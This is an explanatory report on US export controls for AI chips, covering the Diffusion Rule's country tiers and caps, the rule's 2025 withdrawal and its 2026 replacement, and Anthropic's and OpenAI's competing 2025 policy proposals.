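# Anthropic and OpenAI on AI chip export controls and country tiers

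## The Diffusion Rule's country tiers and what replaced them

Export controls on AI chips determine which foreign buyers may receive the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has unusual power over this trade because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its controls to every country with the Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups and set how much computing power each could buy. That spring, Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule, while OpenAI wanted to redraw the groups. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before anyone had to comply, and the current controls look quite different.

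An export license is government permission for a particular sale abroad. The seller names the goods, the buyer and the use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the decision usually belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the regulations. BIS also grants "license exceptions", which let any seller who meets their terms ship without applying for a license.

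In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it argued that the Chinese government was using vast resources and civilian technology to modernize its military, and that advanced chips would help with weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. A year later, BIS extended the controls to other countries of concern and to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China.

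That left many countries where an ordinary buyer needed no license. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule itself, BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in such countries to buy chips. The agency's earlier controls rested on the view that even a few chips could help a hostile military. With the Diffusion Rule, it was also responding to a new worry about very large clusters, the thousands of chips working together that a developer needs to train a frontier model, and about where in the world companies would build them.

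### How a chip order met the rule

The rule required a license for chip exports to every country but exempted most orders. It measured orders in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The chip counts that most people quote are the rule's limits divided by that figure. The White House published nearly the same counts in its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

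| Limit on Tier 2 buyers | TPP | H100s (approx.) | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-license threshold | 26.9 million | 1,700 | One buyer, one calendar year |
| Country cap | 790 million | 50,000 | One country, 2025 to 2027 in total |
| Country cap with a government-to-government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | One country, 2025 to 2027 in total |
| National validated end user | 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One company in one country, early 2025 to 2027 |

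The Diffusion Rule's restrictions depended first on the buyer's tier. The tier numbers are shorthand for lists of countries in the regulation. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose these allies and partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Tier 3 was China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, all of which remained under the existing near-ban. Every other country was in Tier 2.

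The rule's restrictions depended on both the buyer's location and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered. A Chinese-owned data center in Germany counted as a Tier 3 buyer. A Polish company's data center in Germany could not use the Tier 1 exception either, though BIS would presume that it should approve the license.

A true Tier 1 buyer could order unlimited chips after a one-time certification. Among other things, it had to certify that it would not rent companies outside Tier 1 enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for the most advanced systems.

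Poland and Israel were among the countries that objected to being placed in Tier 2. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but the rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and the other seventeen, including Poland, in Tier 2 with most of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

If a Polish cloud company had ordered 1,000 H100s in 2025, the order would have been small enough to need no license, and the chips would not have counted against Poland's cap. For 10,000, the company would have had to apply for a license. BIS would have presumed approval, and the chips would have used up a fifth of what Poland could receive through the end of 2027. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. To stop companies from reserving room they did not need, BIS required a real purchase order with each application, and a license normally lasted one year. A country could get up to twice the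 allocation if its government gave the U.S. government assurances about protecting the chips.

An order for 90,000 H100s would have exceeded Poland's entire cap, so the company's only practical course was to become a validated end user, which meant applying to BIS for advance approval of its data centers. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS explained the effect with an imaginary company. Every chip that company receives under a license counts against the host country's cap until it is approved, when it gets its own allocation and stops drawing on the country's. In return, a validated end user had to meet requirements for cybersecurity, supply chains, staff and ownership, including a demanding federal standard for cloud security.

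BIS offered this status in two forms. A "national" validated end user could come from any country outside Tier 3, and its limit applied separately in each country where it built and rose each quarter. Our Polish company could have held about 80,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2025 and about 100,000 in the fourth, so it would have had to wait until October for its 90,000. The 320,000 in the White House fact sheet was the highest limit, which a company could reach only in 2027. BIS set each limit about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so even a trusted company from Tier 2 would have stayed a generation behind the frontier in any one country.

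The "universal" form was for companies from Tier 1, especially the large American cloud providers. A single approval let them build in any country outside Tier 3, but they could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

### A limit per buyer, not per order

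Critics and defenders of the rule have described how its no-license threshold worked differently. The White House wrote of "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 advanced processors, which suggests that a buyer could place any number of orders below that size without a license. If so, a smuggler could have bought 1,600 chips every week without a license.

Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, one buyer could receive at most 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year from all sellers combined, regardless of the number of shipments. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors did not qualify at all. In a January notice to exporters about filing codes, BIS (2025) also described the limit as applying per end user and per calendar year.

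The exception still had two gaps. The allowance renewed each January, so a single buyer could have collected about 5,100 H100s without a license by the end of 2027. The exception also limited each buyer but not the number of buyers in a country, so ten companies with no common parent could have taken 17,000 H100s in a year, none of which would have counted against the country cap. BIS would have relied mostly on paperwork to learn whether the companies were really separate. Each buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Only shipments of about 200 H100s or more required advance notice. A smuggler could not have evaded the threshold by splitting orders, but might have done so by using enough shell companies and signing false statements.

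### Withdrawal before the first deadline

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The agency promised to rescind it formally and issue a replacement later.

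Protests from partner governments supported the diplomatic complaint. The claim about innovation was a forecast that can't be checked because the rule never operated. BIS did not dispute the problem the rule was meant to address. On the same day, it issued guidance to help companies prevent diversion in their supply chains and warned of the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models.

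The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Until then, the text stayed in the regulations but was not enforced, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still had any effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster described that uncertainty in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its account of the rule that ended it.

### What governs chip exports now

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the government twice changed its policy on chip sales to China itself. The first case was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the earlier control limits, with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. In July it said it would grant the licenses.

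The second change went much further. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce supply in the United States and that the buyer has adequate security, and they may send China no more than half the volume that American customers receive. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory, so Chinese companies can now apply, with some chance of approval, for chips at least as strong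 as those the Diffusion Rule rationed to Poland.

BIS filed the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

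Its main target is remote access. Existing controls covered chip shipments to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data center. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller anywhere needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, counted across all the data centers that an operator runs as one linked system. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let any Tier 2 buyer receive each year without a license. Data centers that already supply such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

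The second part now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials. The department has said it may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' export-control status.

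The same rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, lists the deletions: the Tier 1 exception, the no-license threshold, the country caps, the validated end user scheme for data centers, and a separate control on exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced AI models.

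Gayed presents these changes as one of the largest acts of deregulation in modern technology policy, while the law firm Morrison Foerster places them in a long expansion of controls that began in October 2022. The law firm's reading fits practice better. BIS never enforced the provisions it deleted, so removing them did little to reduce anyone's burden, while the limits on remote access and the five-country list add new ones.

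The new system still treats countries differently. Arms-embargoed countries face the strictest terms. Exporters also need licenses for two other groups of countries that BIS had singled out before 2025, and now for five newly added countries. They need none for most of the rest, including Poland. The system lists risky destinations but doesn't limit quantities, so no country has a cap and no buyer has a yearly allowance. It also lacks Tier 2's central arrangement, which let a government or company get more chips by accepting security terms. An American headquarters is now what exempts a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil from the license requirement.

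Congress may add to these controls. Lawmakers have proposed including three bills in the annual defense authorization act, though all three were still proposals in early December 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. None of the bills would bring back country tiers or caps.

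## Anthropic's case for keeping the rule and tightening Tier 2

On April 29, 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic asked the department to keep the rule and make it stricter. Anthropic, which needs large amounts of computing power to train and run its Claude AI models, made these requests in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed while BIS was collecting public views on the rule. The company expected AI systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive in late 2026 or 2027. It believed the first country to build them would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so export controls would help most if applied immediately.

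Anthropic (2025) had already made most of these requests on March 6, in its recommendations to the White House for the AI Action Plan, a national strategy that the administration was drafting. It asked for a lower no-license threshold, agreements with countries where smuggling was likely, more money for BIS and controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. The passage on the threshold is the same in the recommendations and in Anthropic's later comment. The administration restricted the H20 in April, and the comment praised that decision.

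### Agreements with Tier 2 governments

Anthropic wanted to make more use of the agreements that already let a Tier 2 government double its country cap. It proposed that countries with secure data centers and good controls on technology be able to get more chips or move to a better tier. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign a government-to-government agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

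A high-risk country would have had to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic had mentioned smuggling in March and added remote access in April. BIS made remote access the main target of its replacement rule in November 2026.

The 50,000 figure matches the country cap, but Anthropic's condition would have covered more than the cap did. Validated end users' chips fell outside the cap, so a large American cloud company could have built a cluster of more than 50,000 chips in a Tier 2 country without any promise from that country's government. Under Anthropic's proposal, a high-risk country would have needed an agreement for that cluster too. Anthropic did not name the high-risk countries or explain how officials should identify them. It also did not make clear whether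 the 50,000 figure applied to one data center or a whole country.

The chip industry's main trade group thought that the tiers themselves were a mistake. Two weeks before Anthropic's comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to use the country groups already in the export regulations, which companies knew how to apply. Anthropic's plan would have let a country that BIS had put in the wrong tier earn its way out, but exporters would still have had to learn a second classification.

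### The threshold calculation

Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and objected that a Tier 2 buyer could order that many without review and without using any of its country's cap. It asked the government to lower the threshold but proposed no new number, leaving the End-User Review Committee to choose one after weighing the smuggling risk against the needs of ordinary buyers. The committee is the interagency group that decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, a list of restricted buyers, and which become validated end users, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*.

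Anthropic warned the next day, in a public summary titled *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), that people could make several purchases just under the limit. Since the limit applied to each buyer's yearly total, a smuggler would have needed several companies that appeared to have different owners.

Thirty such companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in one year for about $1.2 billion. That is slightly more chips than a Tier 2 country's whole cap for 2025 to 2027. With a lower threshold, buying that many chips would have taken proportionally more companies. The table uses Anthropic's price, and its three lower thresholds are illustrative.

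| Yearly threshold (H100s) | Cost per company | Companies needed to buy 50,000 in one year | Companies needed over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | $40 million | 30 | 10 |
| 850 | $20 million | 59 | 20 |
| 500 | $12 million | 100 | 34 |
| 100 | $2.4 million | 500 | 167 |

The calculation assumes that a smuggler can hide the common owner of thirty shell companies, that each company will sign a false certification, and that sellers will supply $40 million of chips to companies with little history. The last assumption might have been the hardest to meet, because sales through distributors did not qualify for the exception. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to drop that restriction, arguing that a data center's supplier normally knows the end user anyway, since the two have to plan its networking and power supply. If so, a company that existed only on paper would have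 had trouble placing an order, though one with a real building and a plausible business might have managed it.

Anthropic also wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. If shell companies are that easy to create, halving the threshold would have done less than checking who owned the buyers.

The association wanted a higher threshold. The processing performance of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years, and it expected performance to double or triple again. BIS had set the limit in computing power, so a buyer could have bought only about 425 chips a year if each were four times as powerful as an H100. The association feared that the limit would soon affect ordinary data centers unrelated to frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the exception served legitimate buyers, but without a proposed number, nobody could estimate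 how many of them a lower limit would have affected.

### Enforcement and the request not to pause

Anthropic wanted more funding for BIS, though it named no sum. But the administration had recently cut the agency's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*. The Semiconductor Industry Association also doubted that BIS had the resources to enforce the rule, but it wanted a simpler rule. Anthropic's other proposals depended on the extra money, because a lower threshold would have produced more license applications and officials would have had to check that foreign governments were keeping their agreements.

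Anthropic also asked BIS to keep the rule and its May 15 deadline in force while the agency considered any changes. It argued that a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Its main evidence was Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 before the administration restricted the chip. Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million, for $16 billion. Anthropic also cited Chinese imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023.

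These figures show strong Chinese demand for products that companies could still buy legally. They are weaker evidence about the Diffusion Rule, which did not change the controls on China itself. To stockpile before May 15, a Chinese company would have had to buy through a third country. Anthropic said Chinese firms were stockpiling before the deadline but gave no figures for such purchases. Companies also had other reasons to order H20s. A Reuters story that Anthropic cited linked the jump in orders to the popularity of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab.

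BIS stopped enforcing the rule before the deadline and took eighteen months to replace it, leaving the kind of gap Anthropic had warned about. It is hard to tell how much Chinese companies gained from the gap, because the administration was also reopening direct sales to China. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s, as many chips as twelve Tier 2 country caps combined, were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. The Chinese government was holding up these shipments because it had not approved imports on that scale.

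### Where companies build data centers

Anthropic defended the country caps partly as a way to keep data centers in the United States. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centers both at home and abroad. Some foreign governments were offering investment and energy worth hundreds of billions of dollars to attract these companies. Without the caps, Americans might depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. Anthropic compared this risk to what happened in chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and in solar panels and batteries, which American companies developed and Chinese companies now dominate.

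The caps never took effect, so later construction offers a partial test of Anthropic's forecast. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data (何, 2026). The forecast runs to between 2028 and 2030 and could still come true, but so far the trend is in the other direction.

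The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that every Tier 2 country got the same cap, so Luxembourg could import as many chips as India. It also objected that a single large cloud company could use up a country's cap and leave nothing for its competitors. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed. BIS's requirement of a real purchase order would have discouraged such applications, but a large company could still have placed a real order first.

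More broadly, the association worried that the caps would push customers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic thought those customers had no good alternative. By its figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only a fifth of the older 910B chips came off the production line without defects.

The evidence from 2026 favors Anthropic on this point, at least in the short term. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it depends on weaker chips. A country that is short of good chips at home is unlikely to export many. The association also worried that in the longer term, foreign customers would design their systems around other suppliers and might not return.

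### Computing power and the lead over China

Anthropic based its case for the rule on the claim that more computing power produces more capable AI. It cited scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. It added that AI chips double in power about every two years, so a country that can buy only older chips falls further behind each year.

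Anthropic warned that by 2027 training could cost such a country ten times as much. At the pace it cited, that gap takes six to seven years to develop, so the warning fits a country still using chips from about 2020. The warning also assumes that the export limit stays the same. In January 2026 the administration changed the limit for China by allowing applications to buy the H200.

Anthropic cited an analysis by Epoch AI as evidence that controls were already working. Chinese labs had been catching up with American ones in the computing power they used for training, but from late 2021 they increased it only threefold a year, while American labs increased theirs fivefold. But the US government did not require licenses for AI chips going to China until late August 2022, when it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD before BIS issued its general rule that October. Those controls may have prolonged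 the slowdown, but they cannot explain why it began.

Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, which released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American labs for the same result. In written answers to Congress, Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, said that DeepSeek had probably obtained the chips for R1's underlying model before the controls were tightened in October 2023. R1 is therefore poor evidence of how well the tighter controls worked.

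By late 2026 Chinese labs were still behind, but only by months. Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that companies offer to the public in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he found the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release in November, compared with 130 days for R1 at its release. These two releases do not show the growing American lead that Anthropic predicted.

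Other estimates are larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, puts the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months overall.

These estimates cannot show whether export controls preserve an American lead, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Some of the gap comes from comparing open models with closed ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi. American export controls cannot be the reason for Ergo's lag. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

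China has also obtained many chips despite the controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A small gap could therefore mean that chips matter less than Anthropic believed, which would weaken its case, or that Chinese labs got the chips they needed because enforcement was weak, which would strengthen the case for tighter rules.

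The gap between the best models also doesn't measure how many copies of them each country can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China; Wang puts the figure at about seven. More computing power lets a country run more research experiments at once and use more AI systems in its economy and military. An American lead of three months in model quality could therefore come with a much larger lead in what the country can do with AI.

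### Anthropic's position since the withdrawal

Anthropic kept asking for strict controls after BIS abandoned the rule. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the finished plan, Anthropic welcomed many of the administration's recommendations but said strict export controls were still a crucial next step.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used stronger language about the H200. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, five days after BIS opened the way for sales to China, he compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

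Critics had accused Anthropic of lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. In July 2026, during a debate over proposed American restrictions on Chinese AI, Amodei denied this and set out his national security priorities (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). The debate over open weights is related to the one over chip controls because governments cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas chip controls act earlier, when a lab is still trying to train the model.

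That September, Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. ITI had asked Congress to remove the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act from the annual defense bill. Anthropic supports all three, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). ITI replied that its members broadly agreed the bills would undermine American technology and should not advance in the defense bill. It had already told lawmakers that the bills would hurt the country's dominance in global markets.

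The Chip Security Act deals with the same risk as the lower threshold Anthropic requested in 2025, but would do so by tracking chips after the sale. For the five countries on its new license list, BIS's November 2026 rule went further than Anthropic's request, but it left buyers in most other former Tier 2 countries with no limit.

### Anthropic's commercial interests

Anthropic stood to gain from the policies it recommended. It wrote in its comment that American labs could not get as much computing power as they wanted. Limits on foreign buyers could leave more chips for American companies, including Anthropic. Export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, which make some of the leading open models. Open models can be much cheaper than Anthropic's. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed one that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general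 index at 30% of the price.

Anthropic's investors and suppliers had different interests from its own. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, partly from chips they designed. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. The Diffusion Rule would have given large American cloud companies an advantage over foreign rivals but also limited how much they could build abroad. Google criticized the rule, and both Google and Nvidia belonged to ITI when it opposed the three bills. Anthropic's position suited its interests as a buyer of chips and a competitor of Chinese labs, but it conflicted with the public positions of Google and Nvidia, which supply it with chips and money.

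## OpenAI's proposal to redraw the tiers around democratic commitments

OpenAI sent the White House its own recommendations for the AI Action Plan on March 13, 2025, a week after Anthropic. Both companies wanted strict controls on China and accepted dividing countries into three tiers. But Anthropic was mainly concerned with keeping chips away from China, while OpenAI also wanted as many countries as possible to build on American AI.

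In the submission's chapter on export controls, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, started from two terms that companies use to estimate sales. The total addressable market is everyone who might buy a product, and the serviceable addressable market is the part a seller can realistically reach. For American AI, Lehane took the total market to be the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market to be the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails", which in practice meant American systems. He wanted the government to help as many of these countries as possible commit to building on those rails.

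On this view, losing an American chip sale does harm because the customer may turn to Huawei or to DeepSeek's free models. Lehane expected China to spread its AI by pressuring countries that needed infrastructure money, as he thought it had done with Huawei's equipment. He did not estimate the size of either market or say how many countries were undecided.

Lehane proposed ending the country caps and moving many Tier 2 countries into the top group. These changes were larger than the "updates to the AI diffusion rule" described in OpenAI's public summary of the submission, which OpenAI (2025) also published on March 13.

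### Entry tests and conditions for each tier

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which later became OpenAI's first overseas partner, is a good test case for the scheme. The Diffusion Rule had put it in Tier 2.

Lehane gave two definitions of Tier I. Under the shorter one, a country could qualify by committing to democratic AI principles and deploying AI in ways that give its citizens more freedom. The longer one covered American allies and countries that had made the commitment and posed a relatively low risk of diversion. The UAE would have needed only the commitment under the shorter definition, but under the longer one officials would also have had to judge its controls on re-exports.

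To win customers in Tier I, Lehane wanted the government to drop the caps, encourage investment across borders and promote software that runs best on American chips. He also wanted it to coordinate worldwide bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, and represent American companies in the bodies that write safety standards. He asked it to keep existing license exceptions and named the one for chip manufacturing, which BIS kept.

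In return, data centers in Tier I countries would have had to meet security conditions. Lehane suggested barring them from dealing with the armed forces or intelligence services of Tier III countries and from using Chinese equipment or models that put privacy or security at risk. Companies headquartered in Tier I countries would have had to keep control of the data centers. Lehane also wanted common standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and the protection of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model.

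Tier II would include only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. They would face stronger controls on chip exports, but the government would help them improve their security and would publish a clear process for moving up. A Tier II country could reach Tier I by adopting democratic AI principles and managing diversion better. Lehane did not say how long it would have to go without further diversion. He also proposed public-private partnerships to develop hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip that could, for example, help verify its location.

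It is unclear whether Tier II countries would have had caps. Lehane listed ending caps among his measures for Tier I and wrote that the Tier II measures would be added to these. Read literally, this would end caps in Tier II as well, but he did not explain what his "stronger controls" would limit instead.

One provision would have let a single buyer in a Tier II country get advanced chips before the country's government had earned a better tier. The buyer would have had to meet Tier I's security conditions, accept further controls on its corporate governance and install technical protections against diversion. The Diffusion Rule's validated end user scheme served a similar purpose. However, one of Lehane's Tier I conditions was control by a company headquartered in Tier I. If the UAE had been in Tier II and officials had applied that condition strictly, Microsoft could have used the provision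 to build there, but G42, the country's leading AI company, could not have. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have applied to become a national validated end user.

Tier III also has two definitions. Lehane first described it as China and a small group of countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and later as China and all other countries under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Haiti and Somalia, which are not Chinese allies. For Tier III, he wanted to keep the existing controls and possibly extend them to chips used for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nvidia's H20 fits that description because its fast memory helps with inference. Although Lehane did not name the H20, OpenAI's position on China that March was close to Anthropic's.

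### A country with no clear tier

Outside Tier III, the scheme sorts countries by whether they have committed to democratic AI and whether they have a history of diversion.

| | No history of diversion | History of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to democratic AI** | Tier I | Tier II until it manages diversion better |
| **Not committed** | Tier I for an American ally; otherwise no clear tier | Tier II |

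Suppose the UAE had a clean record but declined to make the commitment, perhaps because it wanted to keep buying from both American and Chinese suppliers. It could then enter Tier I only as an ally, and in 2025 it hosted American forces but had no mutual defense treaty with the United States. It could not be in Tier II, because Lehane limited that tier to countries with a record of diversion. It was also not under an arms embargo.

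Officials could have handled uncommitted countries in several ways, but each would have undermined part of the plan. Putting them in Tier I would have left no country with a reason to commit. Putting them in Tier II would have recreated the large middle group that OpenAI wanted to shrink. Barring them from American chips would have led them to buy from Huawei.

Lehane may have assumed that almost every country would sign, since they would give up little and get unlimited chips. If so, a country's tier would have depended almost entirely on its diversion record, which is a weak guide to future risk. A country that has never imported many AI chips may have a clean record only because it has had few to divert, and smugglers could choose it because its record is clean.

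### What "democratic" would have required

Lehane gave three principles for democratic AI. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow clear safety standards. The third is that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten or coerce other states.

All three commitments concern how a country handles AI, and none requires elections, a free press or independent courts. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, yet it could have met all three by opening its market, letting residents use AI freely and keeping AI out of political policing. An elected government that used facial recognition to track protesters could have failed to meet them.

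A practical argument for such a test is that the United States cannot use chip licenses to turn monarchies into democracies, but it might get promises about what runs in a particular data center. If it sold only to democracies, it would also lose wealthy customers in the Gulf, whom China would gladly supply if it had the chips.

The promises are hard to check because governments keep their surveillance programs secret, whereas anyone can see whether a country holds contested elections. Surveillance also needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a government could run it in a small part of a large data center. Once the chips are installed, the United States could threaten to withhold later shipments but could not easily take back the earlier ones. A ruler whom no court or legislature can overrule would also struggle to make a binding promise about his own security services.

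The market principle is also in tension with the bans. Lehane wanted free competition and freedom for users, but he also wanted governments to keep out Huawei's chips and some Chinese models. There are security reasons for keeping them out, and he argued that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. But the bans would also have removed some of OpenAI's competitors and made buying American part of what counted as democratic.

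Lehane left it to the US government to set out the principles. He didn't say which agency would judge whether a country met them, what evidence it would need, or whether a country could appeal. The government would therefore have decided whether the UAE was democratic enough while also trying to sell it American technology.

### Comparison with the Diffusion Rule and Anthropic's requests

The table shows how each plan would have treated the UAE in 2025.

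| | Diffusion Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Tier 2; licenses for larger orders | Tier I if committed and low-risk; Tier II with a diversion record; otherwise unclear | Tier 2; an agreement before hosting over 50,000 chips if smuggling risk is high |
| Country cap | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 | None in Tier I; unclear in Tier II | Keep, with more chips for secure countries |
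| Small orders | No license up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year | No proposal | A lower threshold |
| Moving up | Government assurances could double the cap | Adopt democratic AI principles and manage diversion | Secure data centers and good controls could earn a better tier |
| China | Near-ban | Near-ban, possibly extended to inference chips; bans on Huawei chips abroad | Near-ban, extended to the H20 |

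For a country with a clean record, OpenAI's plan was much looser than the others. Anthropic would have kept the UAE under a chip limit until it earned access to more, while OpenAI would have removed the limit as soon as the UAE qualified for Tier I. OpenAI also did not argue, as Anthropic did, that caps would keep data centers in the United States. It later addressed the concern about their moving abroad by asking partner countries to invest in American data centers.

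BIS's November 2026 rule is closer to OpenAI's structure than to Anthropic's. Its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion resembles Tier II, and its exemption for American companies in those countries resembles Lehane's condition on corporate control. But BIS did not adopt a democratic test or publish a way for countries to get off the list.

### OpenAI's overseas data centers

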